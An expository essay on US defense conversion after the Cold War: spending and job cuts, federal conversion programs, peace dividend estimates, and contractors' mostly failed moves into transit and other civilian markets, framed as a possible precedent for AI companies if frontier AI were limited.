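# US Defense Conversion after the Cold War and Its Lessons for Redirecting AI Companies

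## The cuts in military spending and the meaning of conversion

Defense conversion is the movement of people, factories and technology from military production to civilian work. In the United States the term usually refers to the decade after the Cold War, when the federal government bought far fewer weapons and paid for programs to help the companies, workers and towns that had depended on those purchases.

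The military contractors of the 1990s are a possible precedent for AI companies. If governments agreed to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, the companies that build those models would have to find other work for their researchers and computers. How good the precedent is depends on what the contractors did and on how conversion is defined.

### The size of the drawdown

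Military budgets began to fall before the Cold War ended, because Congress was trying to control the federal deficit. Budget authority, the new money that Congress grants each year, peaked in fiscal year 1985. Outlays, the money the government spends, lag behind because a ship or an aircraft takes years to build after Congress funds it. Sources put their peak anywhere from 1987 to 1989.

Budget authority for national defense fell by 33 percent after inflation between fiscal years 1985 and 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. Other measures show a smaller decline. Thomson (1998), in *Defense-related employment and spending, 1996–2006*, a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put defense purchases at $409 billion in 1987 and $315 billion in 1996, in 1992 dollars, a fall of 23 percent. Their share of gross domestic product fell from 7.2 to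 4.6 percent over the same period.

Spending on weapons fell much more than the budget as a whole. *How Military Procurement Went South* (Mehuron 1998), a chart page in the magazine of the Air Force Association, an advocacy group for air power, shows procurement falling 65 percent, from $127 billion in 1985 to $44.5 billion in 1997. *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen 1999), a paper on displaced defense workers for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to organized labor, puts the cut at nearly 70 percent. But it also gives procurement outlays of $110 billion at the 1987 peak and $51 billion in 1996, a 54 percent drop if both figures are in the same dollars. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of years and from whether they count money granted or money spent. Nearly all procurement money goes to private companies, so by any of these measures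 contractors faced a cut of more than one-third.

*Adjusting to the Drawdown* (1992), a report by the Defense Conversion Commission, which advised the Secretary of Defense, called the post-Cold War cut in military spending the mildest and most gradual of the past half-century. Defense spending fell from 39.3 percent of gross domestic product at its 1944 peak to 3.7 percent four years later, and from 14.5 to 10.2 percent in the three years after the Korean War. This time, the Commission expected it to fall from 6.5 percent in 1986 to 3.6 percent in 1997. But the Commission based this forecast on President Bush's January 1992 budget, and the Clinton administration, which took office three weeks after the Commission reported, planned deeper cuts.

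The job figures need more care than the budget figures. Thomson's estimates are the ones that most later writers borrow:

| Defense-related jobs (thousands) | 1987 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private industry | 3,544 | 2,123 | −1,421 |
| of which manufacturing | 1,802 | 879 | −923 |
| Armed forces | 2,235 | 1,532 | −703 |
| Civilian staff of the Defense Department | 1,122 | 814 | −308 |
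| Civilian staff of other government bodies | 41 | 23 | −19 |
| All defense-related jobs | 6,942 | 4,492 | −2,450 |

Estimates of the jobs lost in the drawdown vary with which jobs are included. A figure of 900,000 may cover only factory jobs, while 1.4 million covers all private industry and 2.5 million adds soldiers and government employees. Powers and Markusen use the first two figures and also give a total of "more than 2 million" for planned cuts, which includes soldiers. The Commission's widely quoted 960,000 is a model's forecast from planned budgets. It covers only private jobs lost from 1991, when the decline was already well under way.

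Of the 1.4 million jobs lost in private industry, about 817,000 were tied directly to defense purchases. The other 604,000 were indirect, at firms further up the supply chain that made such things as castings or circuit boards. Counting only the famous contractors therefore misses a large share of the loss.

These totals are net changes in the number of positions that military spending supported, not counts of people out of work. Some positions disappeared when a worker retired or a plant switched to civilian orders. Powers and Markusen nonetheless write that 1.4 million workers "lost their jobs". Layoffs can also exceed the net change, since one contractor may be hiring while another is firing. Powers and Markusen cite a tally of 164,000 layoffs in 1993 and 235,000 in 1994, compared with a government forecast of 118,000 lost manufacturing jobs a year. They thought the gap was too wide to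 be explained by new defense hiring.

Even the largest of these numbers was small relative to the national economy, where total employment grew by 17 million between 1987 and 1996. But the losses were large in some places. According to Powers and Markusen, the Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs, 45 percent of the total, between 1988 and 1994.

### How a military contractor's business works

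A prime contractor, a company that sells directly to the Defense Department, may have no other important customer. The department writes the specification, which often covers the manufacturing process as well as the product, and pays for much of the development. A large program can support a plant for a decade or more, and losing one can end a business. When the government canceled the T-46 trainer aircraft in 1987, 3,000 people lost their jobs and the manufacturer, Fairchild-Republic, stopped making airplanes. *Defense Companies*, which gives this example, is the fullest contemporary description of the defense business. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, published it in 1992.

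Prices in this market often start from the contractor's costs. Under a cost-based contract, the government reimburses the expenses its rules allow, including a share of overhead, and adds a fee, so the company has little reason to look for a cheaper way of doing the work. Other contracts leave more of the financial risk with the company. Northrop and McDonnell Douglas reportedly spent $750 million of their own money on a fixed-price competition to develop a new fighter, and lost.

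Performance usually wins the competition for a military contract. Designers of a fighter push speed, range or stealth to the limit and treat cost as secondary, while designers of an airliner put safety and cost first. Military production runs are also short. In 1990 Boeing was finishing about twelve 737 airliners a month and planned to complete its work on one B-2 bomber a month. Engineers and machinists who have spent their careers on military work know a great deal about difficult materials and tight tolerances, but may never have had to cut the cost of a part by ten percent.

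The Pentagon also employed more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors to protect taxpayers from waste and fraud, and contractors hired tens of thousands of people to respond to them. The cost of complying goes into overhead, which raises the cost of any civilian product made in the same plant. Companies that served both markets therefore tended to separate their military and civilian operations. Rockwell Collins, which made cockpit electronics for military and civilian aircraft, shared research between the two sides but kept nearly everything else separate.

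One accounting rule could discourage even a willing company from developing civilian products. Suppose a plant has $10 million a year in overhead, all charged to military contracts, and managers use a tenth of the plant to develop a civilian product. Government auditors could assign a tenth of the overhead to the new product, and the government would then pay $1 million less on the military contracts, long before the product had earned anything. The Defense Conversion Commission wanted the department to suspend this practice for up to two years per project. Companies also had to repay part of the government's development costs when they sold civilian products based on military technology, and they worried that the department would pass their technical data to competitors.

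Finally, a company with one customer doesn't need a sales force, dealers or advertising. A Raytheon executive, explaining why the missile maker bought civilian companies instead of building its own, said, "We knew almost nothing about commercial marketing."

Much of this account of the barriers comes from contractors, who were also asking for lighter rules. Some exceptions suggest the barriers were not absolute. GE Aircraft Engines combined its military and civilian work in everything except marketing and still met the Pentagon's requirements. The aerospace division of Allied Signal, a maker of aircraft components, did about half its business with the military and shared people, facilities and accounting systems between the two sides of the business. Both made products that civilian aircraft also need, while builders of tanks or missile submarines had no comparable civilian market.

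### What counts as conversion

People who argued about conversion in the 1990s often meant different things by the word. The Office of Technology Assessment used it narrowly, for a company that develops a new civilian product line with the workers, know-how and perhaps the equipment that used to serve the military, and finds the financing and marketing to sell it. Boeing's helicopter division did this in the 1970s when it built trolley cars, and most of the engineers came from the helicopter side. The Defense Conversion Commission used the word for any shift of people, skills, technology, equipment or facilities from defense into other economic uses. By that definition, a machinist's move from a closed missile plant to a furniture factory is part of conversion, even if the missile company never tried to convert.

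The choice of definition largely determines whether conversion is judged a success. In a growing economy, most laid-off workers eventually find other work, so conversion in the Commission's sense will nearly always look like a success, even if conversion in the narrow sense fails at every company. The narrow sense, moving a military producer's own people, plants or technology into civilian production, is the useful one for judging what companies can do.

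Diversification means adding civilian business to a military company, whether or not any military resources move. Raytheon diversified in 1965 by buying Amana Refrigeration, which had its own experience of making and selling household appliances. Raytheon had already developed a microwave oven from its radar work, an example of spin-off, the use of military technology in civilian products. (Spin-on is the reverse, as when weapons makers adopt commercial electronics.) When Vietnam War orders declined a few years after the purchase, Raytheon laid off 8,000 people, mostly from defense plants around Boston. Diversification had protected the corporation and its shareholders but had done little for those workers.

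Reconversion is a company's return to the civilian products it made before a war. General Motors was building its prewar car models again within a couple of months of the end of the Second World War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Summary and Findings* (1992). Perhaps 80 percent of companies needed no new tooling for their first postwar production, because they could take their old machines out of storage. This speed encouraged later advocates of conversion, but it was a poor guide to the 1990s, because many contractors had spent forty years making weapons and had no earlier product to return to.

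A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications. Imaging sensors, for example, are used in both surveillance systems and video cameras. The Commission remarked that, at a general level, most important technologies are dual-use, so the label is little help in judging whether a particular company could sell a project's results to civilians.

Defense dependency is the share of a company's or a plant's sales that goes to military customers. A low figure for a whole company can hide plants that depend heavily on military sales. General Electric made only about a sixth of its sales to government in 1990, but its aerospace division was essentially a military business. In 1986 that division employed 7,800 of the 41,000 workers in the Pittsfield, Massachusetts, area. By 1991 fewer than 3,000 of those jobs remained, and General Electric's other businesses, such as light bulbs and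 jet engines, did not help Pittsfield.

Dependency is also the easiest of these quantities to misread, because a company can lower it without converting anything. In 1992 Martin Marietta, a missile and electronics contractor, bought General Electric's defense electronics business. The sale made General Electric less dependent on defense, but the same plants went on making the same products for the same customer under a new owner. Dependency can also rise without any move into military work. In 1991 General Dynamics, which built fighters and submarines, planned to sell its light-aircraft subsidiary, Cessna, which would make it more dependent on defense. A fall in dependency is evidence of conversion only if civilian sales grew within the company and military people, plants or technology contributed to that growth.

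### Three positions

The conversion debate included three views of what government should do. The market-adjustment view was that military companies should shrink and markets should reassign their people and capital. Goldman and Kapstein came close to this view in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, but they also wanted government to maintain demand and retrain workers. Advocates of planned conversion, including Powers and Markusen, wanted government both to help military producers and their workers switch to civilian work and to create civilian demand for what they could make. Supporters of civil-military integration, including the Defense Conversion Commission, wanted to remove the rules that separated military and civilian production, so that one industrial base could serve both.

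Part of the disagreement was about values, such as how much a government owes to people whose jobs it created and then ended, but much of it was about facts that can be checked. Goldman and Kapstein held that conversion inside a plant almost never works, and pointed out that after Korea and Vietnam contractors had dropped most of their civilian ventures within five years. Their opponents could reply that the contractors had lost their customers. Washington abandoned its plan for a standard trolley car and later cut transit subsidies, just as military orders recovered. The first two camps disagree mainly about whether contractors failed because they lacked ability or because they lacked buyers. The case for integration depends more on whether smaller suppliers were already selling to both markets, and whether federal money for dual-use research produced anything that customers bought. All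 three views also rest on assumptions about how displaced workers fared when their employers did not convert.

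## The peace dividend and the federal conversion programs

Congress began funding conversion while the three camps were still arguing, and it took ideas from all of them. Even supporters of market adjustment accepted the retraining money, and the funding for dual-use research suited those who wanted a single industrial base for military and civilian production. Advocates of planned conversion got little of the public purchasing they had asked for.

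Federal spending on conversion is hard to pin down. Writers give totals of $1.7 billion, $16.5 billion and $19 to $20 billion for what sounds like the same effort. These totals cover different periods, and officials had a lot of freedom in deciding what to count.

### The first money and the 1992 act

In 1990 Congress set aside $200 million of Pentagon money for conversion. The Labor Department was to get $150 million to retrain workers. The other $50 million was for the Economic Development Administration, the branch of the Commerce Department that makes grants to struggling communities.

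Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to President Clinton, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy Assistant to the President for Economic Policy* (1993) that it took more than 18 months for any of the money to leave the Defense Department. Sperling was criticizing the previous administration, but the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also found slow spending. GAO's *Defense Conversion* (1994) reports that the Labor Department had committed only $97 million of its $150 million by July 1993. The Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed six of the community grants and doubted the value of three, including $1.75 million to rebuild a tourist pier where the new jobs would be low-paid summer work.

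In October 1992 Congress passed a much larger package, the Defense Conversion, Reinvestment, and Transition Assistance Act, as one division of the annual defense authorization. An authorization sets up a program, and a separate appropriation supplies the money. *Analysis of Defense Conversion Legislation* (Alison and Almquist 1993), an annex to the Defense Conversion Commission's report, examines both the authorization and the appropriation laws line by line. The act authorized $1.512 billion, with $686 million for people, $132 million for communities and $694 million for industry and technology. The largest item, $254 million, was for early retirement from the armed forces. The total exceeded both the House's proposal of $1 billion and the Senate's of $1.2 billion because the negotiators kept nearly every item in either proposal.

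The appropriation law and its accompanying report listed $1.767 billion for conversion. More than $300 million of this was for research, such as infrared sensors and superconductors, that the Pentagon had funded in earlier years without calling it conversion. Alison and Almquist concluded that many of the programs on Congress's lists had little to do with conversion.

The conversion programs were in the Pentagon's budget mainly because of an accounting rule. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 set separate ceilings on defense, international and domestic spending through fiscal year 1993. Domestic spending was close to its ceiling and defense was well below, so Congress could add money for retraining and business advice only by counting it as defense spending. The Defense Conversion Commission wanted many of these programs moved to agencies whose missions fit them better. The arrangement also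 exposed the technology programs to critics in Congress, who later complained that the programs did too little for defense.

The Commission reported on December 31, 1992, two months after the act passed. It concluded that conversion posed no "extraordinary problems for the nation" and that economic growth would help displaced workers more than any program. It also advised against justifying large public works, such as high-speed trains, as a way to offset the drawdown. It warned that technology programs would do little to ease the transition because companies sometimes need a decade or longer to turn a new technology into a product.

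Much of the act did not meet the Commission's criteria, which included clear objectives and measurable results. One program set aside $65 million to turn 1,000 to 2,000 displaced people into teachers, or $32,500 to $65,000 each. The Commission found the help for soldiers and the Pentagon's civilian employees generally adequate. It wanted much stronger programs for workers in private industry, where the main federal program for dislocated workers reached about 4 percent of them.

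### The Clinton initiative

The Bush administration opposed many parts of the act, and the Defense Department did not begin distributing the money until March 11, 1993, when President Clinton announced the Defense Reinvestment and Conversion Initiative at a Westinghouse electronics plant. Sperling presented the plant as a model because it was applying military skills to problems such as traffic control, and its share of civilian work was growing from 16 percent in 1986 toward 50 percent. A reporter asked why a company that had laid off 4,500 workers counted as a success.

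The $1.7 billion figure refers to fiscal year 1993 alone, and at least three lists of programs add up to roughly that amount. One, in the appropriation, comes to $1.767 billion. Another came from the White House, whose budget staff had found only $1.4 billion of conversion money in the 1992 legislation. The administration added $300 million from redirected funds and a proposed economic stimulus. Sperling told reporters that the match with the older figure was a coincidence.

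GAO worked from a third list, the Pentagon-funded part of Clinton's plan, which came to $1.669 billion. The administration reached this figure by adding 12 existing programs, worth $520 million, that Congress had never counted as conversion. It also cut the programs in the authorization act by about a third. Together, the three lists used by Congress and the White House contained 52 different programs.

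The larger figure of $19 to $20 billion is the planned total for fiscal years 1993 to 1997. *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (Schmidt 1993), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, puts it at $19.29 billion. About half, $9.5 billion, was for high-technology programs outside the Defense Department, such as civil aviation research. Another $4.5 billion was for dual-use technology inside the department, and the remaining $5.3 billion was for workers, military personnel and communities.

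The White House gave the total as $19.5 billion, which Clinton rounded to $20 billion. In July 1993 he also promised $5 billion for communities that were losing military bases. He explained in *Remarks Announcing the Defense Conversion Plan and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1993) that some of this was already in the $20 billion, so adding the two figures counts that money twice.

Officials had to decide how much of a general program to count as conversion. They counted a technology program in full if they thought it offered "direct conversion opportunities", and at half its cost if it offered only some. A $200 million program in the second group added $100 million to the total, whether or not half the money reached military contractors. Officials also estimated that people affected by defense cuts would use 15 to 20 percent of a planned $2 billion-a-year retraining program for all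 displaced workers, so they counted $300 to $400 million of it a year. Sperling called these estimates conservative but admitted there was "no exact science" to them.

The retraining estimate turned out far too high. The plan included $1.5 billion for the Labor Department to retrain displaced defense workers over the five years, but Powers and Markusen found that only $159 million went to workers from private industry. The rule of counting half is harder to check, because a research program might employ a former missile engineer years later or not at all.

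The $16.5 billion is what the government provided over the same five years, according to a tally by Greg Bischak, an economist at the National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament, which campaigned for conversion. Powers and Markusen reproduce his yearly figures. The tally leaves out the $179 million that the Pentagon had paid contractors toward merger costs by September 1996, which would raise the total to about $16.7 billion.

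| Fiscal year | Planned in 1993 ($ millions) | Provided, Bischak's count ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,692 | 2,069 |
| 1994 | 3,222 | 3,843 |
| 1995 | 4,367 | 4,260 |
| 1996 | 4,796 | 3,874 |
| 1997 | 5,213 | 2,440 |
| Total | 19,290 | 16,486 |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same programs, but they show that funding ran slightly ahead of the plan through 1995 and that the shortfall came entirely in the last two years. In his policy brief for Foreign Policy In Focus, Bischak blamed partisan attacks on conversion and a Congress that wanted a smaller deficit and more defense spending.

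That explains only part of the 43 percent fall between 1995 and 1997. More than half of the fall came from aid to departing military personnel, which dropped from $985 million to zero as the armed forces finished shrinking. The effect of the political attack is clearer in the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), which shared the cost of dual-use projects with industry. Its funding fell from $472 million in 1993 to $195 million in 1996, and in 1997 a smaller program with purely military aims replaced it.

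### Slow spending and where the money went

The new programs started slowly. By the end of July 1993, ten months into the fiscal year, 20 of the 52 programs that GAO tracked had committed little or none of their money, a total of $12 million. Most of the TRP's programs were in this group. The other 32 had committed $1.1 billion, but about half of that was for payments and health benefits for civilian employees leaving the Defense Department. Most of the rest went to programs that predated the 1992 act. GAO attributed the delay to the Bush administration's opposition, the change of administration and the time it took to design new programs.

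Much of the delay was temporary. In a June 1994 follow-up, also titled *Defense Conversion* (1994), GAO found that the Pentagon had committed $2.7 billion of the $3.2 billion available for fiscal year 1993. The total was higher than in the earlier lists partly because payments to departing civilian employees had far exceeded the $72 million Congress expected. By then the White House's budget office had raised the estimated cost of the five-year plan to $21.6 billion, and the Pentagon's share had risen from 42 to 59 percent.

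The table below groups Bischak's figures by who or what received the money.

| Use of the money, fiscal years 1993–97 | $ billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense technology: the TRP, other dual-use programs and shipbuilding | 7.0 | 42% |
| New civilian industries: high-technology research and help for manufacturers | 4.8 | 29% |
| People leaving the military | 3.4 | 21% |
| Communities, and workers at Energy Department sites | 1.2 | 7% |
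| Displaced defense workers from private industry | 0.16 | 1% |
| Total | 16.5 | 100% |

About 70 percent of the money went to technology programs, even though the Commission had warned that these would not help much during the transition. Schmidt had also predicted that the programs would do little to reduce layoffs. The TRP, by far the best known of them, received $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of the total.

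Private defense workers received about $1 for every $21 that went to people leaving the military, although private industry lost more jobs than the armed forces and the Pentagon's civilian staff combined. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because laid-off contractor employees could also use unemployment insurance and the general program for displaced workers. The administration had deliberately chosen to rely on general programs. Sperling said it wanted to stop creating a separate training program for every kind of job loss.

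Only part of the $16.5 billion went to conversion in the narrow sense. Separation payments to soldiers clearly didn't count. Bischak judged that only 12 percent of the defense technology money, or about $800 million, had any real conversion benefit, because most of the dual-use projects leaned toward military production. He was judging the spending as someone who wanted civilian products. A supporter of civil-military integration would count a cheaper or better military component made with commercial technology as a success.

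### How large the saving was

People usually mean by the peace dividend the money that the government saved by spending less on the military. The Defense Conversion Commission preferred to define it as the chance to put people and resources to other productive uses. The money is easier to add up, but the result depends on a choice. The saving is the difference between what the government spent and what it would have spent otherwise, added up over a number of years:

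Saving = sum over all years of (baseline spending − actual spending)

Nobody can observe what military budgets would have been without the cuts, so every estimate of the peace dividend assumes a baseline. A higher baseline produces a larger estimate.

Mehuron (1999), in *The Peace Dividend*, assumed that the Pentagon's budget would have stayed at its 1985 peak of $424.6 billion a year (in 2000 dollars) through 2004, for a total of $8.5 trillion. Actual and planned budgets for 1985 to 2004 came to $6.4 trillion, which leaves a dividend of $2.1 trillion. The assumption is close to the most generous available, because it treats the highest budget of the period as normal.

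Bischak put the saving between 1993 and 1997 at only $81 billion. The shorter period accounts for some of the difference, but most of it comes from the baseline. Mehuron's yearly figures can be used to recalculate the saving for the same five years:

| Baseline for 1993–97 | Saving ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Budget held at its 1985 level (2000 dollars) | 695 |
| Budget held at its 1990 level (2000 dollars) | 416 |
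| Budget held at its 1992 level (2000 dollars) | 207 |
| Bischak's estimate (baseline not given) | 81 |

Bischak's figure is so low that he was probably comparing actual spending with a plan that already included most of the cuts made under President Bush. Reischauer (1992), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, showed the Senate how much the choice of baseline matters. The Bush administration's 1991 plan already put defense budgets for 1993 to 1997 more than $350 billion below their 1990 level after inflation. Its next plan, in January 1992, cut programs by another $44 billion. The size of the peace dividend therefore depends heavily on whether the budget is compared with the 1990 level or with the 1991 plan.

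In the best-known estimate of how the government used the money, Bischak calculated that 80 percent of the $81 billion saving went to reducing the federal deficit. His brief counts the $16.5 billion of conversion programs as the other 20 percent. If the saving were measured against the 1990 level of spending, the same programs would be only about 4 percent of it. His broader point, that the programs were a small part of the saving, holds with any baseline. The programs also equaled only a little over 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

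It is less certain that the rest went to the deficit. No law assigned the money to deficit reduction, and tax revenue and other spending were changing at the same time. Air Force Magazine argued that higher spending on nondefense programs had offset the dividend. Its publisher lobbied for larger Air Force budgets and Bischak's organization lobbied for conversion, and neither could trace the savings to a particular use.

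### Whether lower military spending raised growth

Bischak regarded the money that went to the deficit as a lost opportunity, but many economists saw deficit reduction as a good use of it. When the government borrows less, more private savings remain for companies to invest in better equipment, which eventually lets workers produce more. Reischauer considered a permanent defense cut of about half a percent of gross domestic product (GDP), or $30 to $40 billion a year by 1997. He estimated that using all of it to reduce the deficit would eventually raise consumption per person by about 1.5 percent, though the gains would not begin for five to ten years.

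The losses would come sooner. Each $10 billion cut from defense outlays would eliminate about 200,000 defense jobs, although Reischauer expected the peak fall in total employment to be less than a third of that. Using the savings for tax cuts or benefits would avoid most of the short-term damage to the wider economy but would give up the long-term gain.

The Defense Conversion Commission reached similar conclusions from six computer simulations, which compared the planned drawdown with keeping defense spending at its 1992 level. The savings went toward the deficit in two simulations, to taxpayers in two and to other government spending in two. In the simulations, the drawdown lowered annual growth by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points in the short run and raised unemployment in 1995 by up to half a percentage point. By 2001 the economy could be about 1 percent, or $60 billion, larger if the country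 invested the savings instead of consuming them. These results depend heavily on the models' assumptions about how investment affects productivity.

In *The Peace Dividend*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Knight, Loayza and Villanueva (1996) looked for the effect in panel data, which follow many countries over several years. They extended a standard growth model so that military spending could slow growth by reducing investment in capital and by making the use of resources less efficient. They found both effects, and their simulations implied a "substantial" long-run gain in output from lower military spending. They noted that earlier studies had produced ambiguous results.

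IMF (1997) used a simpler method, comparing the ten developing countries where military spending as a share of GDP rose most between 1985 and 1992 with the ten where it fell most. It did the same with smaller groups of industrial countries. It judged the results for investment broadly consistent with those of Knight and colleagues. This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of military spending from the effects of other events in those countries, such as a debt crisis or the end of a war.

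A later estimate appears much more precise. Peace Science Digest's *The Effects of Military Spending on Economic Growth* summarizes 2017 work by d'Agostino, Dunne and Pieroni, which found that a 1 percent increase in military spending lowers growth by 9 percent over 20 years, with larger losses in wealthier countries. If the 9 percent is a cumulative loss of output, it comes to a little under half a percentage point of growth a year. But it is unclear from the summary whether the 1 percent is a share of GDP or of the military budget. For a country that spends 5 percent of GDP on its military, an increase of 1 percent of GDP would be twenty times as large as an increase of 1 percent of the military budget.

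On balance, the evidence suggests that lower military spending brings economic gains, but slowly. These studies estimate averages across many countries, so they don't show how much of American growth in the 1990s came from the drawdown. They also measure the effect of lower spending, not of conversion programs. A country could get these gains without converting any plants, which strengthens the case for market adjustment. But higher national output after ten years does little for workers who lose their jobs in the first year.

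### Where the cuts stopped

The size of the dividend also depended on how far the cuts would go. In his 1992 State of the Union address, President Bush told Congress that the cuts would be "this deep, and no deeper". Policy Analysis (1992) calculated that his plan amounted to a 35 percent decline after inflation between 1985 and 1997. Clinton proposed to go further and bring defense outlays down to about $228 billion by 1998, in 1993 dollars, from $332 billion in 1990.

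The Defense Department's Bottom-Up Review of 1993 then limited further cuts. The review set out the forces the country would need without a Soviet enemy, and it called for enough troops and weapons to fight two regional wars at the same time. The decline in spending slowed at about this point. According to Mehuron's figures, the Pentagon's budget fell by 23 percent after inflation between 1990 and 1994, but by only 6 percent over the next six years.

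Advocates of conversion thought the cuts had stopped too early. Bischak wanted the government to cut further and put every dollar saved into public needs such as transit and clean water. Another brief in Foreign Policy In Focus reported that agreement on the two-war strategy had broken down by the later 1990s over its cost and the threats it assumed. Congress nevertheless gave the Pentagon $11 billion more than it had requested for 1997. This gave contractors some reason to expect military orders to stabilize, and less reason to risk entering an unfamiliar civilian market.

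The worldwide decline has since reversed. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice* reports that after the Soviet Union collapsed, military spending as a share of world GDP nearly halved from its peak of the 1970s and 1980s. Advanced economies began raising it markedly after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014. The Center for Global Development's *Military Spending and IMF Surveillance* describes a further surge after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2026 governments are looking for ways to pay for larger military budgets while public debt in advanced economies averages more than 100 percent of GDP.

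## The case for letting military contractors shrink

Three sets of authors, for different reasons, made the best-known arguments for market adjustment, the view that contractors should shrink instead of converting.

Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had worked for Boeing, argued that contractors had neither the skills nor the motive to succeed in civilian markets. Kenneth Adelman, who had directed the federal Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Norman Augustine, the chairman of Martin Marietta, based their case on the historical record, in which they found few successes. Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz, who studied defense policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried more that Congress would keep buying weapons from surplus plants unless the government paid the plants to close.

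Their reasons form a four-step argument. Contractors are poor at marketing, distribution and controlling costs. The civilian markets they might enter already have good suppliers. Skilled people and capital will therefore move to better uses sooner if contractors let them go than if contractors keep them while looking for new products. Money that keeps a surplus plant open also keeps its managers, workers and local politicians lobbying for more weapons. Each step needs its own evidence. Evidence that a helicopter company builds bad trolley cars, for example, doesn't show that its engineers will quickly find better jobs.

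### Skills and motives

In the 1960s NASA paid Weidenbaum to study military contractors' attempts to enter new markets. In *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (1969), he attributed the failures to a lack of ability and motivation.

Besides a sales force, contractors lacked skill at trading quality against price, which civilian manufacturers do constantly. A refrigerator at half the usual price may sell well even if it is noticeably worse, but a second-best missile may not be worth buying at any price. One contractor's chief executive said, "Our company doesn't know how to cut corners well enough." Contractors also had little capital relative to their sales, and investors put a low value on their shares, which made buying a civilian company with stock expensive.

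Contractors also had little motivation to make civilian ventures work. Chief executives told interviewers that military orders would keep growing in the long run and paid at least as well as risky civilian ventures. They seldom assigned senior managers or their best engineers to the new businesses. Weidenbaum (1967) noted in *Strategies for Diversification of Defense/Space Companies* that few contractors won as many as one in three of the major competitions they entered, yet they often expected their first civilian venture to succeed and gave it less time than they would give a weapon. Some of the ventures may therefore have failed because the companies put little effort into them.

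Weidenbaum became more pessimistic about conversion over time. In 1967 he gave contractors guidelines for diversifying and told them to do it while business was good. Weidenbaum (1990), in *The Weak Case for Conversion Legislation*, concluded that moving defense technology into civilian uses would be a difficult and undesirable public policy. Weidenbaum (1992), in *The Future Of The U.S. Defense Industry*, advised contractors to cut capacity through mergers, sales and closures, because those that ignored pleas for conversion had the best chance of surviving. This advice was about companies' survival, and what is best for a company may not be best for its workers or its town.

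His figures from the 1960s show that contractors could change under some conditions. They come from the Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's trade group:

| Share of aerospace companies' sales (percent) | 1960 | 1965 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 76 | 55 | 55 |
| NASA and other government customers | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| Commercial aerospace | 13 | 14 | 22 |
| Products outside aerospace | 9 | 9 | 9 |

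In five years, sales to NASA and other government customers grew from almost nothing to more than a fifth of contractors' total sales, while products outside aerospace stayed between 8 and 11 percent. Contractors moved easily to a new customer that wanted advanced machines in small numbers and paid for their development, but they made almost no progress in markets further from their own. Boeing's 707 airliner and integrated circuits were exceptions that advocates of conversion could cite. Even civilian aircraft were risky, however, and Weidenbaum counted the Convair 880 and 990 jets among the industry's most dismal failures.

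Government work did not guarantee success either. In 1964 and 1965 California paid aerospace companies about $100,000 each for four studies on transportation, waste, crime and the handling of state information. Critics found the studies weak on the subject matter and politically naive. All four recommended further work costing at least $1 million a year, and by 1969 the state had carried out none of it. The companies won other civilian contracts, however.

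Competition was another obstacle. In *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Sapolsky and Gholz pointed out that the American economy had no shortages for a converted plant to fill. They contrasted it with Russia, where they believed large defense plants had switched to making milking machines and diapers to meet pent-up demand. The Russian example is weaker than they thought. *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (Bergstrom, 2013) reports that Russia's civilian output, including that of its defense plants, had fallen to 37 percent of its 1991 level by 1998.

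Sapolsky and Gholz limited their argument to prime contractors. They thought many smaller suppliers already combined military and civilian work. Kelley and Watkins, who surveyed plants, also disputed the idea that the defense industry was isolated from civilian industry.

### Trolley cars, subway cars and buses

The best-known failures before 1990 were in mass transit. Boeing's helicopter division won orders for trolley cars from Boston and San Francisco in 1973. According to *Defense Companies*, the division accepted a schedule for Boston that left no time to test a new design thoroughly in operation. The cars entered service in January 1977, and the brakes and other major parts developed problems within weeks. Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year, lost tens of millions of dollars and settled with Boston without delivering the last 40 cars.

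But Boeing did solve the technical problems. The modified cars it delivered to San Francisco were reliable, and so were 200 cars for Chicago's elevated railway, where the contract allowed time for testing. Boeing left the business anyway at the end of the 1970s. Orders came in more slowly than it had forecast, each city wanted its own design once Washington backed away from a standard car, and military orders were recovering. Federal transit subsidies didn't peak until 1981, so the later cuts can't explain Boeing's exit. The venture also replaced few jobs, employing at most 550 people, compared with 13,000 at the helicopter plant during the Vietnam War.

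Rohr Industries, which made housings for aircraft engines, bid below its expected costs to win an order for 450 rail cars from San Francisco's new rapid transit system, then took an order for 300 more from Washington. Rohr promised far more sophisticated cars but delivered them late, with faults in the brakes, doors and seals that persisted after extensive changes. It gave up on rail cars in 1976.

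Two years later Rohr sold its bus subsidiary, Flxible, to Grumman, which made fighters for the Navy. Grumman tested a new Rohr-designed bus much as it would have tested an aircraft, using computer analysis and a punishing test track. It didn't run a long trial on city streets. Soon after the buses entered service, a supporting frame snapped on a bus in New York, and Grumman agreed to refit about 2,900 of them. Grumman sold Flxible in 1983. Grumman was diversifying rather than converting, because it didn't try to use its own technology, equipment or workers. The episode shows that its managers misjudged an unfamiliar business, but not whether aircraft workers could build buses.

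Allied Signal, by contrast, did little better than break even on electronic controls for transit cars, although the controls worked well and it was the leading North American maker for about 15 years. Company officials partly blamed habits from military work. Transit orders were too irregular to justify a separate division, so the same organization handled both transit and military work, and it put performance before cost.

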